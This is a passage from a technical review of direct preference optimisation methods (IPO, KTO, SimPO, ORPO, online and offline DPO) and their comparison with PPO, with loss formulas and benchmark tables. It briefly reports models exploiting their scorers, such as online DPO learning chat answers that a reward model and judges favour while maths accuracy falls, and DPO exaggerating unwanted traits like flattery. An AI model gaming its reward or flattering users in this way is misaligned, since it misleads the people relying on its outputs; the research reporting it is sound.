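Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on artificial problems with a handful of responses and no text. In one problem, each pair of responses was compared once, and A beat B and C, while B beat C. DPO learned to always choose A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

IPO controls the gap between two responses' log-ratios but not the probability of either response. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 meet a target gap of 5 even though both responses have become less likely, so IPO does not rule out likelihood displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO is therefore not guaranteed to keep the policy close to the reference model. Hu and colleagues' proof that DPO changes the model's behaviour on prompts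 the reference model already handles ideally also applies to IPO. In the earlier example, where the reference model already matched an 80% preference for A, IPO with β at 1 would raise A's share to 84%, compared with 94% under DPO.

Bradley–Terry also leaves no room for ties. Developers commonly discard pairs of similar quality before running DPO, as Meta did for Llama 3, and so waste judgements they have paid for. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced Bradley–Terry with two older models of choice that give ties a probability. In one of them, with m = βh as the margin, the probabilities are

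$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

With α at log 3, two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Training raises the margin on clear pairs and pulls it towards zero on tied ones. In experiments on translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs worsened DPO's results but not those of the new variants. Automatic metrics supplied the scores, and the "ties" were pairs that a metric or a DPO model had scored as nearly equal, so the experiments did not test ties declared by people.

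### Good and bad responses without pairs

A user who clicks "thumbs down" has judged one response without comparing it to another. Such feedback is cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, but DPO cannot use it. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, needs only a label of good or bad for each response. It takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With r as a response's log-ratio, the loss is

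$$L_{KTO} = \mathbb{E}\,[\lambda_y - v(x,y)], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(r - z_0)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0 - r)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

where z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, and λ_y is λ_D for good responses and λ_U for bad ones. Since z₀ equals the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, the loss compares each response with what the policy typically writes. A developer with few good examples can give them more weight by raising λ_D.

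KTO also treats difficult examples differently from DPO. It weights each example in proportion to σ(u)σ(−u), where u = β(r − z₀). This product peaks at 0.25 when u is zero and falls to 0.018 when u is 4 or −4. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly, whereas KTO gives almost no weight to examples whose reward is far on the wrong side of z₀. This should help when those examples are mislabelled and hurt when their labels are correct but the examples are hard to learn.

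Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the methods on the same data by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. This discards the information about which response beat which, and it can label a decent answer bad because it lost to a better one. KTO still matched or outperformed DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, both when GPT-4 and people judged the responses and on tasks with checkable answers. It could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. If the pretrained model was capable enough, KTO also worked without a supervised stage, which DPO always needed for its best results.

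The team had already tried an even cruder signal, applying PPO's clipped loss to a fixed dataset with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This did as well as DPO on six of seven models and worse on the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Llama, though it was sensitive to its settings.

### Losses without a reference model

In DPO, the reference model restrains the policy and also corrects for length. Suppose labellers prefer a 100-token response with a log-probability of −80 to a 50-token response with a log-probability of −45. The shorter response's log-probability is 35 nats higher, even though the longer one is more predictable per token. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability for each response, which removes most of this difference because the reference model gives the longer response a similarly low total. A loss without a reference model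 has to correct for length in some other way or leave it uncorrected.

| Response | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 100 | −80 | −0.80 |
| Rejected | 50 | −45 | −0.90 |

Two ranking losses without a reference model appeared in spring 2023, shortly before DPO. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give both. SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) compares the totals:

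$$L_{SLiC\text{-}HF} = \max\bigl(0,\;\delta - \log\pi(y_w|x) + \log\pi(y_l|x)\bigr) - \lambda\log\pi(y^*|x)$$

The first term is zero once the chosen response leads the rejected one by δ. The second term applies behaviour cloning to a good response y*, taken from the supervised data or from the model's own best-ranked samples. This keeps the policy from drifting too far.

RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) takes several ranked responses to each prompt and compares averages. With s(y) = log π(y|x)/|y|, its loss is

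$$L_{RRHF} = \sum_{i\,\text{ranked below}\,j}\max\bigl(0,\;s(y_i)-s(y_j)\bigr) - \lambda\log\pi(y^*|x)$$

where y* is the top-ranked response. For the pair in the table, SLiC-HF's ranking term with δ at 1 is 36, while RRHF's is zero because the averages are already in the right order. RRHF uses a reward model to rank the responses, so it removes reinforcement learning but keeps the scorer.

In the KTO experiments, DPO matched or beat SLiC at every model size, with GPT-4 as the judge. The differences were statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters.

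SimPO (simple preference optimisation) combines RRHF's averages with DPO's logistic loss and adds a required margin γ. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write it as

$$L_{SimPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO needs preference pairs but no second model, and dividing by length is meant to discourage long answers. With β at 2 and γ at 0.5, the pair in the table has a margin of 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3 and a loss of 0.85. The margin is positive only when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is more than 0.25 nats above the rejected one's. Unlike SLiC-HF and RRHF, SimPO has no cloning term, so nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far it moves.

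### Preference learning during supervised fine-tuning

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also does without a reference model, and it merges the supervised and preference stages into one. Let p(y) be a response's average probability per token, the exponential of s(y). ORPO adds a preference term to the cloning loss on the chosen response:

$$L_{ORPO} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

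The fractions are odds, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The responses in the table have average probabilities of 0.449 and 0.407, and their log-odds differ by 0.17. The method needs only preference pairs and a base model, and takes one training run instead of two.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether merging the stages helps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a GPT model as the judge.

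| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.7% |
| ORPO in one stage, as designed | 14.8% |
| Supervised stage, then full ORPO loss | 13.4% |
| Supervised stage, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1% |
| Supervised stage, then DPO | 23.4% |

ORPO did much better with a separate supervised stage and without its cloning term, the feature that distinguished it. The preference term works alone partly because it already rewards raising the chosen response's probability. It equals −log p(y_w) − log(1 − p(y_l)) plus a correction, so adding the cloning term counts −log p(y_w) twice. The one-stage version still saves a training run, but it scored about nine points lower in this test.

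### How much the choice of loss matters

Many papers on new losses report a lead over DPO, but the lead means little unless DPO was tuned equally carefully. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave eight losses the same supervised starting point and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. ORPO and the related loss ASFT had no β, so the team added one. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points and ORPO's by 7. After tuning, all eight losses scored between 87% and 93%, so for ASFT, tuning β mattered far more than the choice among losses.

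The losses differed more on the harder UltraFeedback task. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with margins of error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points. ORPO and ASFT appear without their cloning terms.

| Loss | Depends only on the gap between responses? | Reference model? | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | – | – | 2.6% |
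| DPO | Yes | Yes | 19.0% |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Yes | No | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Yes | No | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | No | Yes | 17.3% |
| NCA | No | Yes | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | No | Yes | 15.2% |
| ASFT | No | No | 13.5% |

The four losses that depend only on the gap, which the team calls pairwise, all scored higher than the four that also push each response's score up or down separately, which it calls pointwise. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B, but the two groups were hard to tell apart with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Dropping the reference model had no consistent effect. The two pairwise losses without one scored highest, while the pointwise loss without one scored lowest. SimPO's lead over DPO is inconclusive because their margins of error overlap.

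Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on fitting the general level of scores for each prompt. Adding the same amount to both responses' scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. This would explain why the two kinds of loss performed differently only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, since the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and learns too little on very hard ones for the difference to show. Small controlled experiments support this account, but it remains a hypothesis. Pointwise losses also directly resist likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability, yet they did worse, so preventing that fall does not by itself produce better answers on these benchmarks.

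Most of this evidence relies on GPT models as judges, which may share biases towards certain styles. The team therefore also trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, where it could check the answers. Pairwise losses again performed as well as or better than pointwise ones.

KTO was not among the eight losses, and its results fit the pattern poorly. It scores responses one at a time, as pointwise losses do, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found it at least as good as DPO. The difference may come from KTO's moving baseline z₀, or from tuning, because their early comparisons gave every method the same general settings and varied only the parameters unique to each. Ethayarajh and colleagues also conclude that no loss is best in every setting.

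Other recent work treats the loss as more important. Raheja and Pochhi take it as established that SimPO outperforms DPO, but the ArenaHard figures support this only weakly. Hu and colleagues report that their loss, EXPO, which is outside the family their proof covers, achieved higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data. Neither EXPO nor KTO has been tested in a comparison with as wide a search as Gorbatovski's, so it is unclear how much of their advantage would remain in one.

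The amount of supervised training can also change how the losses rank. Most losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score with only 5% to 10% of the 208,000 supervised examples. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the other pairwise losses, so a reference model may be more useful when the supervised stage is short. All runs used a fixed set of preference pairs, and Gorbatovski and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold when the policy generates new pairs during training.

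## Fixed and freshly sampled preference data

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared losses on a fixed set of preference pairs, but a developer can apply the same DPO loss to a fixed dataset or to responses that the policy has just generated.

### One loop with a refresh interval

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat offline and online DPO as settings of a single loop:

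1. Copy the current policy's weights to a second model, the sampler.
2. The sampler writes several responses to each prompt.
3. A scorer ranks them, and the best and worst become a preference pair.
4. The trainer updates the policy s times on such pairs, then returns to the first step.

With s = 1, this is online DPO, which Mistral used for its Ministral 3 models. If the trainer never returns to the first step, s is infinite and the method is offline DPO. Iterative DPO lies in between and usually completes at least one pass through the prompts before each refresh. Training on a public dataset is further from online training than any of these, because other models wrote the responses and the sampler never matched the policy.

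Refreshing the data lets the scorer judge the responses the policy produces after training has changed it. Suppose the probability of a bad kind of response has risen from 1% to 20% during training. Only 2% of the original pairs contain such a response, but 36% of new pairs will, and the scorer can mark it as rejected there.

However, every refresh needs new labels. A run of 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each needs 48,000 rankings, and with s = 1 each batch of rankings must arrive before the next update. People cannot rank responses that fast, so a reward model, a verifier or a judge model does it instead. Online DPO therefore loses much of DPO's original simplicity, though it still needs no value network.

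The reference model is a separate choice, since the trainer can keep it fixed or replace it with the current policy at each refresh. If each round reaches the exact optimum for the same reward, replacing it gives, after k rounds,

$$\pi_k(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A single round would reach this policy with β divided by k, so some of the benefit of refreshing the reference model may come from a weaker KL penalty.

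### What offline methods must assume about coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that offline DPO and the reward-model pipeline differ. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a bounded true reward, and pairs sampled from the reference model. They also assume that each method learns the reward with a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference model's responses. For DPO, this bound applies to the implicit reward.

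Offline DPO then needs *global coverage*: a constant C_glo such that, for every policy π, every prompt and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} \le C_{glo}$$

If this holds, DPO's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective J is bounded:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{DPO}) = O\bigl(C_{glo}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\bigr)$$

If it fails, some policy meets the accuracy assumption and still has J = −∞. Suppose the reference model never gives response C, and DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both A and B. With β at 0.1, the probabilities of A and B sum to e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the other 9.5% goes to C. This counterexample is stronger than the one by Xu, Fu and colleagues, because the implicit reward is almost exactly right wherever there are data.

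The reward-model pipeline can manage with less. If the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, the policy that maximises it under the KL penalty satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{RLHF}\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\bigr) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The coverage condition then has to hold only for policies within that distance of the reference model. If C_KL is the coverage constant for those policies, the shortfall is O(C_KL √ε), and C_KL is never larger than C_glo. PPO can rely on this weaker condition because, unlike offline DPO, it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own samples.

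The theorem is weaker evidence about real language models than it may appear. The true reward is bounded, so the value of −∞ comes entirely from the KL term and does not mean that the answers are terrible. Language models also give almost every response some probability, so global coverage usually holds, but with an enormous constant. It must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the rarest response, so C_glo is at least the number of possible responses. A constant this large makes DPO's guarantee almost uninformative, but it does not prove that DPO does badly. The local constant can be large too. A policy within 1 nat of the reference model can give a response 10% of the time, more than 20,000 times as often as the reference model does. The theorem also covers a fixed reward model and an exactly optimised policy, and Song and colleagues leave online DPO with newly labelled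 pairs to future work.

Their own method, HyPO, uses fresh samples without scoring them. It applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on unlabelled responses from the current policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO, and HyPO's KL divergence was 49 nats, against 69 for DPO. HyPO's win rate was still lower than the one earlier work reported for PPO. Fresh samples can therefore limit how far a policy drifts without new labels, but the policy needs labels to learn which new responses are better.

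### Early explanations of the gap

In 2024 it was not obvious why online training should outperform offline training, since its reward model usually learns from the same comparisons as offline DPO and new samples therefore add no human judgements. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested several explanations for the gap using T5 models and the IPO loss. For each of four tasks, an 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled a fixed dataset in place of human judges. Offline training used those pairs directly. Online training used the policy's own samples, ranked by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, even though the researchers searched over settings only for the offline runs.

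| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on chat data |
| The fixed responses are poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Slightly better than the starting model |
| Policies classify pairs less accurately than preference models do | Compare accuracy with win rate | Policies were less accurate, but accuracy did not predict win rate |
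| The loss contrasts two responses | Clone the better response instead | Gap remained, except on chat data |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with up to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the online run's data in its original order would reproduce that run exactly, so the difference in results came from the order alone. Shuffling trains the early policy on pairs from a much later one, which it would almost never generate, and the late policy on pairs from earlier ones, which it has already improved on. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples do not have to come from the latest policy. Cloning did about as well on shuffled data as online, so the order mattered much less for it.

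"Coverage" means something different in this result than in the coverage theorem, which is why the two seem to conflict. Song and colleagues require the data to cover everything a policy might write, while the shuffled dataset covers only what one policy wrote during training. The experiment still shows that adding those responses to a fixed dataset is not enough. The most reliable improvement to fixed data was to take at least one response in each pair from the starting model, which makes the first updates nearly on-policy.

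Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples help in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Sampling more often from the current policy helped considerably on a task where the best responses were very short, which the reference model rarely wrote. It made little difference on a task where the best responses were the length the reference model usually wrote. If the best kind of response starts at a probability of 0.1%, the chance that eight samples include at least one is below 1%. Once training has raised that probability to 10%, the chance for eight new samples is 57%, but the old samples will still contain almost none.

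Lowering the probability of rejected responses helped under the same conditions. Offline DPO beat cloning of the preferred responses when good responses were rare, and did about equally well when they were common. Online DPO, which combines fresh sampling with lowering the probability of rejected responses, learned faster and reached better results than offline DPO, PPO or online cloning on the short-response task. Tajwar and colleagues explain that sampling determines which responses the policy can learn about, while penalising rejected responses moves probability between them quickly. A reward model scored the samples throughout, so these gains also depended on its accuracy away from the original data.

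### How often the sampler needs refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the refresh interval directly with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained it on NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, using a verifier that compared final answers. Each DPO pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random incorrect one. They skipped problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. The offline pairs came from the starting model and were labelled by the same verifier, so the experiment tests the value of refreshing the data rather than of having a verifier.

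| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the other four methods' improvement on Math500. Those four are too close to rank, since their standard errors are more than a point. An interval of 100 updates was therefore short enough, and it lets the sampler generate all the responses for those updates in parallel. Refreshing the samples at all mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

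A weaker effective KL penalty may account for part of the gap in the mathematics result, because the semi-online and online DPO runs also refreshed the reference model, while offline DPO kept it fixed. Without those refreshes, online DPO tended to collapse into very short responses. GRPO did equally well with a fixed reference model, but its KL coefficient was much smaller.

The instruction-following experiment avoids this problem because every run kept the reference model fixed. It used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for 1,500 updates. A reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates, and each benchmark had two GPT judges. The published table appears to have its two middle column headings swapped, because a later table in the same paper assigns the figures as follows:

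| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4 judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

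Averaged over the two judges, online DPO's score was 58% higher than offline DPO's on AlpacaEval and 44% higher on ArenaHard. Semi-online DPO again came close to online DPO, but only with short intervals. Training was unstable with an interval of 100 updates, about three passes through these prompts, so an interval that works for one task may not work for another.

These gains depend heavily on one reward model. Athene-RM-8B ranked the training responses and, with an adjustment for length, selected the checkpoint to test. Responses grew longer during online training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model scoring longer responses higher. The online DPO model scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, against 43.5% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. It had probably learned to write chat answers that judges score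 highly more than it had improved in general. Training on a mix of the two kinds of prompt, each with its own scorer, largely avoided this trade-off, and the resulting model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

### When the policy judges its own samples

A self-rewarding model scores its own responses. In the version Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes several responses, grades them using a judging prompt, and trains with DPO on the resulting pairs. The improved model then writes and grades the next round. This removes the need for a separate reward model, but the labels are only as good as the model's judgement. If it picks the better of two similar responses 60% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of just 0.41, so the model learns very little from the pair.

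Another option is to rank responses by the policy's own implicit reward, which needs no judging prompt. Tang and colleagues found that their policies did not rank their own samples significantly better than chance this way, even after online training. This fits the experiment by Lin, Seto and colleagues, in which labels from the implicit reward helped much less than labels from an explicit reward model.

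Such labels can also reinforce mistakes. Suppose the implicit reward favours the worse response by 0.5, or 62% confidence. Labelling that response as chosen treats the guess as certain, and the next DPO update widens the gap. Prompting the model to judge the responses may work better, because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one, but a model that has learned a false claim is likely to rate it highly too. A verifier or a new human comparison can correct an error that the model does not detect, but more rounds of self-judging cannot.

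### Fixed pairs with a useful difference

We can label pairs without judging any response, by assuming that the larger of two models wrote the better one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that such pairs can improve a model even when neither response is better than what it already writes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two kinds of data. The first was a version of UltraFeedback restricted to responses from weaker models. The second paired the model's own responses with those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family.

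| Training | Average over 8 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Cloning the chosen responses from weaker models | 56.1 |
| DPO on pairs from weaker models | 64.5 |
| Cloning its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, own responses over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's responses over its own | 63.2 |

Behaviour cloning trains the model to imitate the chosen response, including its flaws. In DPO's gradient, what the two responses share largely cancels, leaving the direction in which they differ. A strong model can move in that direction from its own starting point. The improvements here are small, but they disappeared when the chosen and rejected responses were swapped, so they did not come from preference training in general.

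An artificial test shows how far a model trained with DPO can extrapolate from its preference pairs. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Cloning responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, with almost every word in its own heading. The pairs show the model which way to change but not how far, and it can just as easily exaggerate an unwanted difference, such as more flattery of the user.

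Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open training recipe whose preference data came from many strong models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. They replaced these data with pairs of responses, always preferring the one from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to the one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tülu 3's supervised 8-billion-parameter model, trained on these pairs instead, matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The chosen responses had to be roughly as good as the starting model's; above that threshold, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses mattered most. Both recipes used fixed data, so the result shows that offline DPO can work without strong teachers, but not that it would match online training.

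### Making fixed data behave like fresh samples

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) compare training on fixed data with online training, and claim to close the gap between them by changing how the trainer uses the data. Their method makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every k steps, it replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy. It also clips each token's log-ratio before computing the loss, with different limits for increases and decreases, so that tokens whose probability has changed too much stop affecting the update.

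On instruction following with Llama 3 8B Instruct, ordinary online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those from offline training. With the two changes, training on the same offline data matched the online results. On mathematics, the GRPO version could sample new data up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy, which agrees with the finding that semi-online DPO does not need constant refreshing.

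Liu and colleagues base their explanation on prospect theory, which KTO also draws on. According to the theory, people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and the clipping is meant to reproduce this distortion. The explanation depends on people misjudging the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way as those of money gambles. The method could work even if they don't, because clipping limits the influence of unsuitable tokens and refreshing the reference model weakens the restraint on the policy.

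The method closes the gap only if the starting reference model assigns a high enough average probability to the tokens in the data. Tang and colleagues similarly found that fixed pairs worked best when at least one response came from the starting model. Fixed data may therefore be adequate when they resemble the policy's own outputs, even if they came from elsewhere.

Avoiding fresh samples is especially attractive for research agents, since each new sample may require a long series of searches. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained an agent with fewer than 10 billion parameters entirely offline, finishing with DPO. The agent scored 13.8 on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and matched or beat two agents trained with online reinforcement learning, WebExplorer-8B and ASearcher-Web-QwQ. Across six benchmarks, *OffSeeker* reports results on a par with online-trained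 agents of up to 30 billion parameters. The comparison shows that offline training can produce a competitive agent. Because the systems also differ in their starting models and training data, it does not show how much the same agent would gain from fresh samples.

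## Direct preference methods compared with PPO

Unlike offline DPO, the standard pipeline trains a separate reward model, samples new responses during training, and updates the policy with PPO. A direct comparison can therefore show which method works better but not which of these differences is responsible. Most such comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now well out of date.

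### Dialogue, safety and code

AlpacaFarm (Dubois and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to run PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and other methods in one setting, using language models to simulate human raters. Its preference data tended to favour longer responses. Janiak, Moska and colleagues, who reused the data in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), note that AlpacaFarm's PPO model picked up this tendency strongly. A simulated judge with the same bias would rate the model's longer responses as better.

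In 2024, Xu and colleagues proved that the DPO loss has solutions the reward-model pipeline cannot produce. They also compared the methods on real tasks, training Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answer beat offline DPO's in 42% of comparisons and lost in 30%, and the rest were ties. Iterative DPO, which used a reward model to label new samples, reduced PPO's lead from 12 percentage points to 8 (36% against 28%).

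None of the DPO models trained on a safety dataset matched PPO on both safety and helpfulness. Leaving out pairs in which both responses were unsafe produced a DPO model that gave safe answers 80.8% of the time and scored 2.46 points above the dataset's official model on helpfulness. Leaving out pairs in which both were safe raised the share of safe answers to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to 2.86 points below the official model, probably because those pairs had taught the model what a helpful answer looks like. The PPO model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and scored 1.69 points above the official model on helpfulness. Four rounds of iterative DPO made the model as safe as PPO did but left it 2.96 points below the official model on helpfulness.

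The largest differences were in programming, where a test suite supplied the reward. The table gives the share of APPS problems that Code Llama 34B solved in at least one of five attempts. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above it.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
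| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Without these changes, PPO did much worse than the model it started from and worse than iterative DPO. A researcher who stopped at the third row would have concluded that DPO was the better method. Xu and colleagues credit larger batches with the most benefit, but in this table the largest gain at every level came from advantage normalisation. This rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the reward. That scale was large here because the reward was 10 for a correct program and 0 for any other. The last change lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, which weakens the KL penalty and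 lets the policy move further from its starting point.

On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, offline DPO solved nothing and produced many meaningless code snippets. When each model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit 10, iterative DPO solved 3.2% of the test problems, supervised fine-tuning 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. PPO's lead over DPO can't come from a learned reward model, because neither method used one for these tasks.

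How the team built the pairs may explain much of DPO's failure. For offline DPO, both programs in a pair came from the dataset. For iterative DPO on APPS, the model wrote only five programs per problem, and if all five failed, the team used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen response. Such a pair contrasts someone else's code with the model's own, so the model learns differences in style as well as correctness. In the later experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, the policy generated both responses in every pair, and online DPO did as well as GRPO on mathematics. DPO's loss can therefore work with a verifier if the pairs are suitable.

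### How much the algorithm matters

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the preference data, algorithm, reward model and training prompts separately. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2, and averaged results over six categories covering 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

The choice of data made the largest difference. Across 14 preference datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 for conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models, to 61.0 for UltraFeedback. Dataset size mattered little. Training on 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer gave 58.0, and training on 158,530 pairs from Anthropic's dataset gave 58.1. AlpacaFarm's comparisons barely changed the starting score, whether people (56.2) or GPT-4 (56.9) had labelled them.

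The team then ran PPO on five of the datasets, training each reward model on the same pairs used for DPO and drawing PPO's prompts from the same dataset.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding, PPO minus DPO | Safety, PPO minus DPO | Truthfulness, PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
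| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

PPO had the higher average in every comparison, but by only 0.7 points overall. Computing UltraFeedback's labels from the average of its separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, instead of from its single overall rating, raised DPO's score by the same amount, from 60.3 to 61.0.

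The average also combines large gains and losses. Ivison and colleagues report that PPO improved safety by 2.3 points over DPO, but nearly all of this came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on those preferences made both models less safe than the one they started from, but the PPO model declined less. The coding gain is more consistent, appearing on all five datasets. PPO's models were also far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems without being prompted, which may account for their better reasoning scores.

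With Anthropic's preference data, PPO led by only 0.1 points across Ivison and colleagues' 11 benchmarks, but by 42% to 30% in Xu and colleagues' comparison, where GPT-4 judged which of two conversational answers was better. The two studies used different starting models and PPO implementations, and most of the 11 benchmarks test skills that dialogue preferences barely affect. PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, one of Ivison and colleagues' benchmarks that also uses a language model as judge.

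Better reward models improved PPO's overall performance only slightly. When the reward model grew from 13 to 70 billion parameters, the gain from best-of-n sampling rose from 5.8 points to 10.3, but PPO's overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of PPO's improvement was in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Of the four reward models, the one with the highest score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, produced the PPO policy with the lowest average. Training prompts that resembled the test questions improved mathematics results but did little for overall performance.

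### Generalisation, diversity and safety

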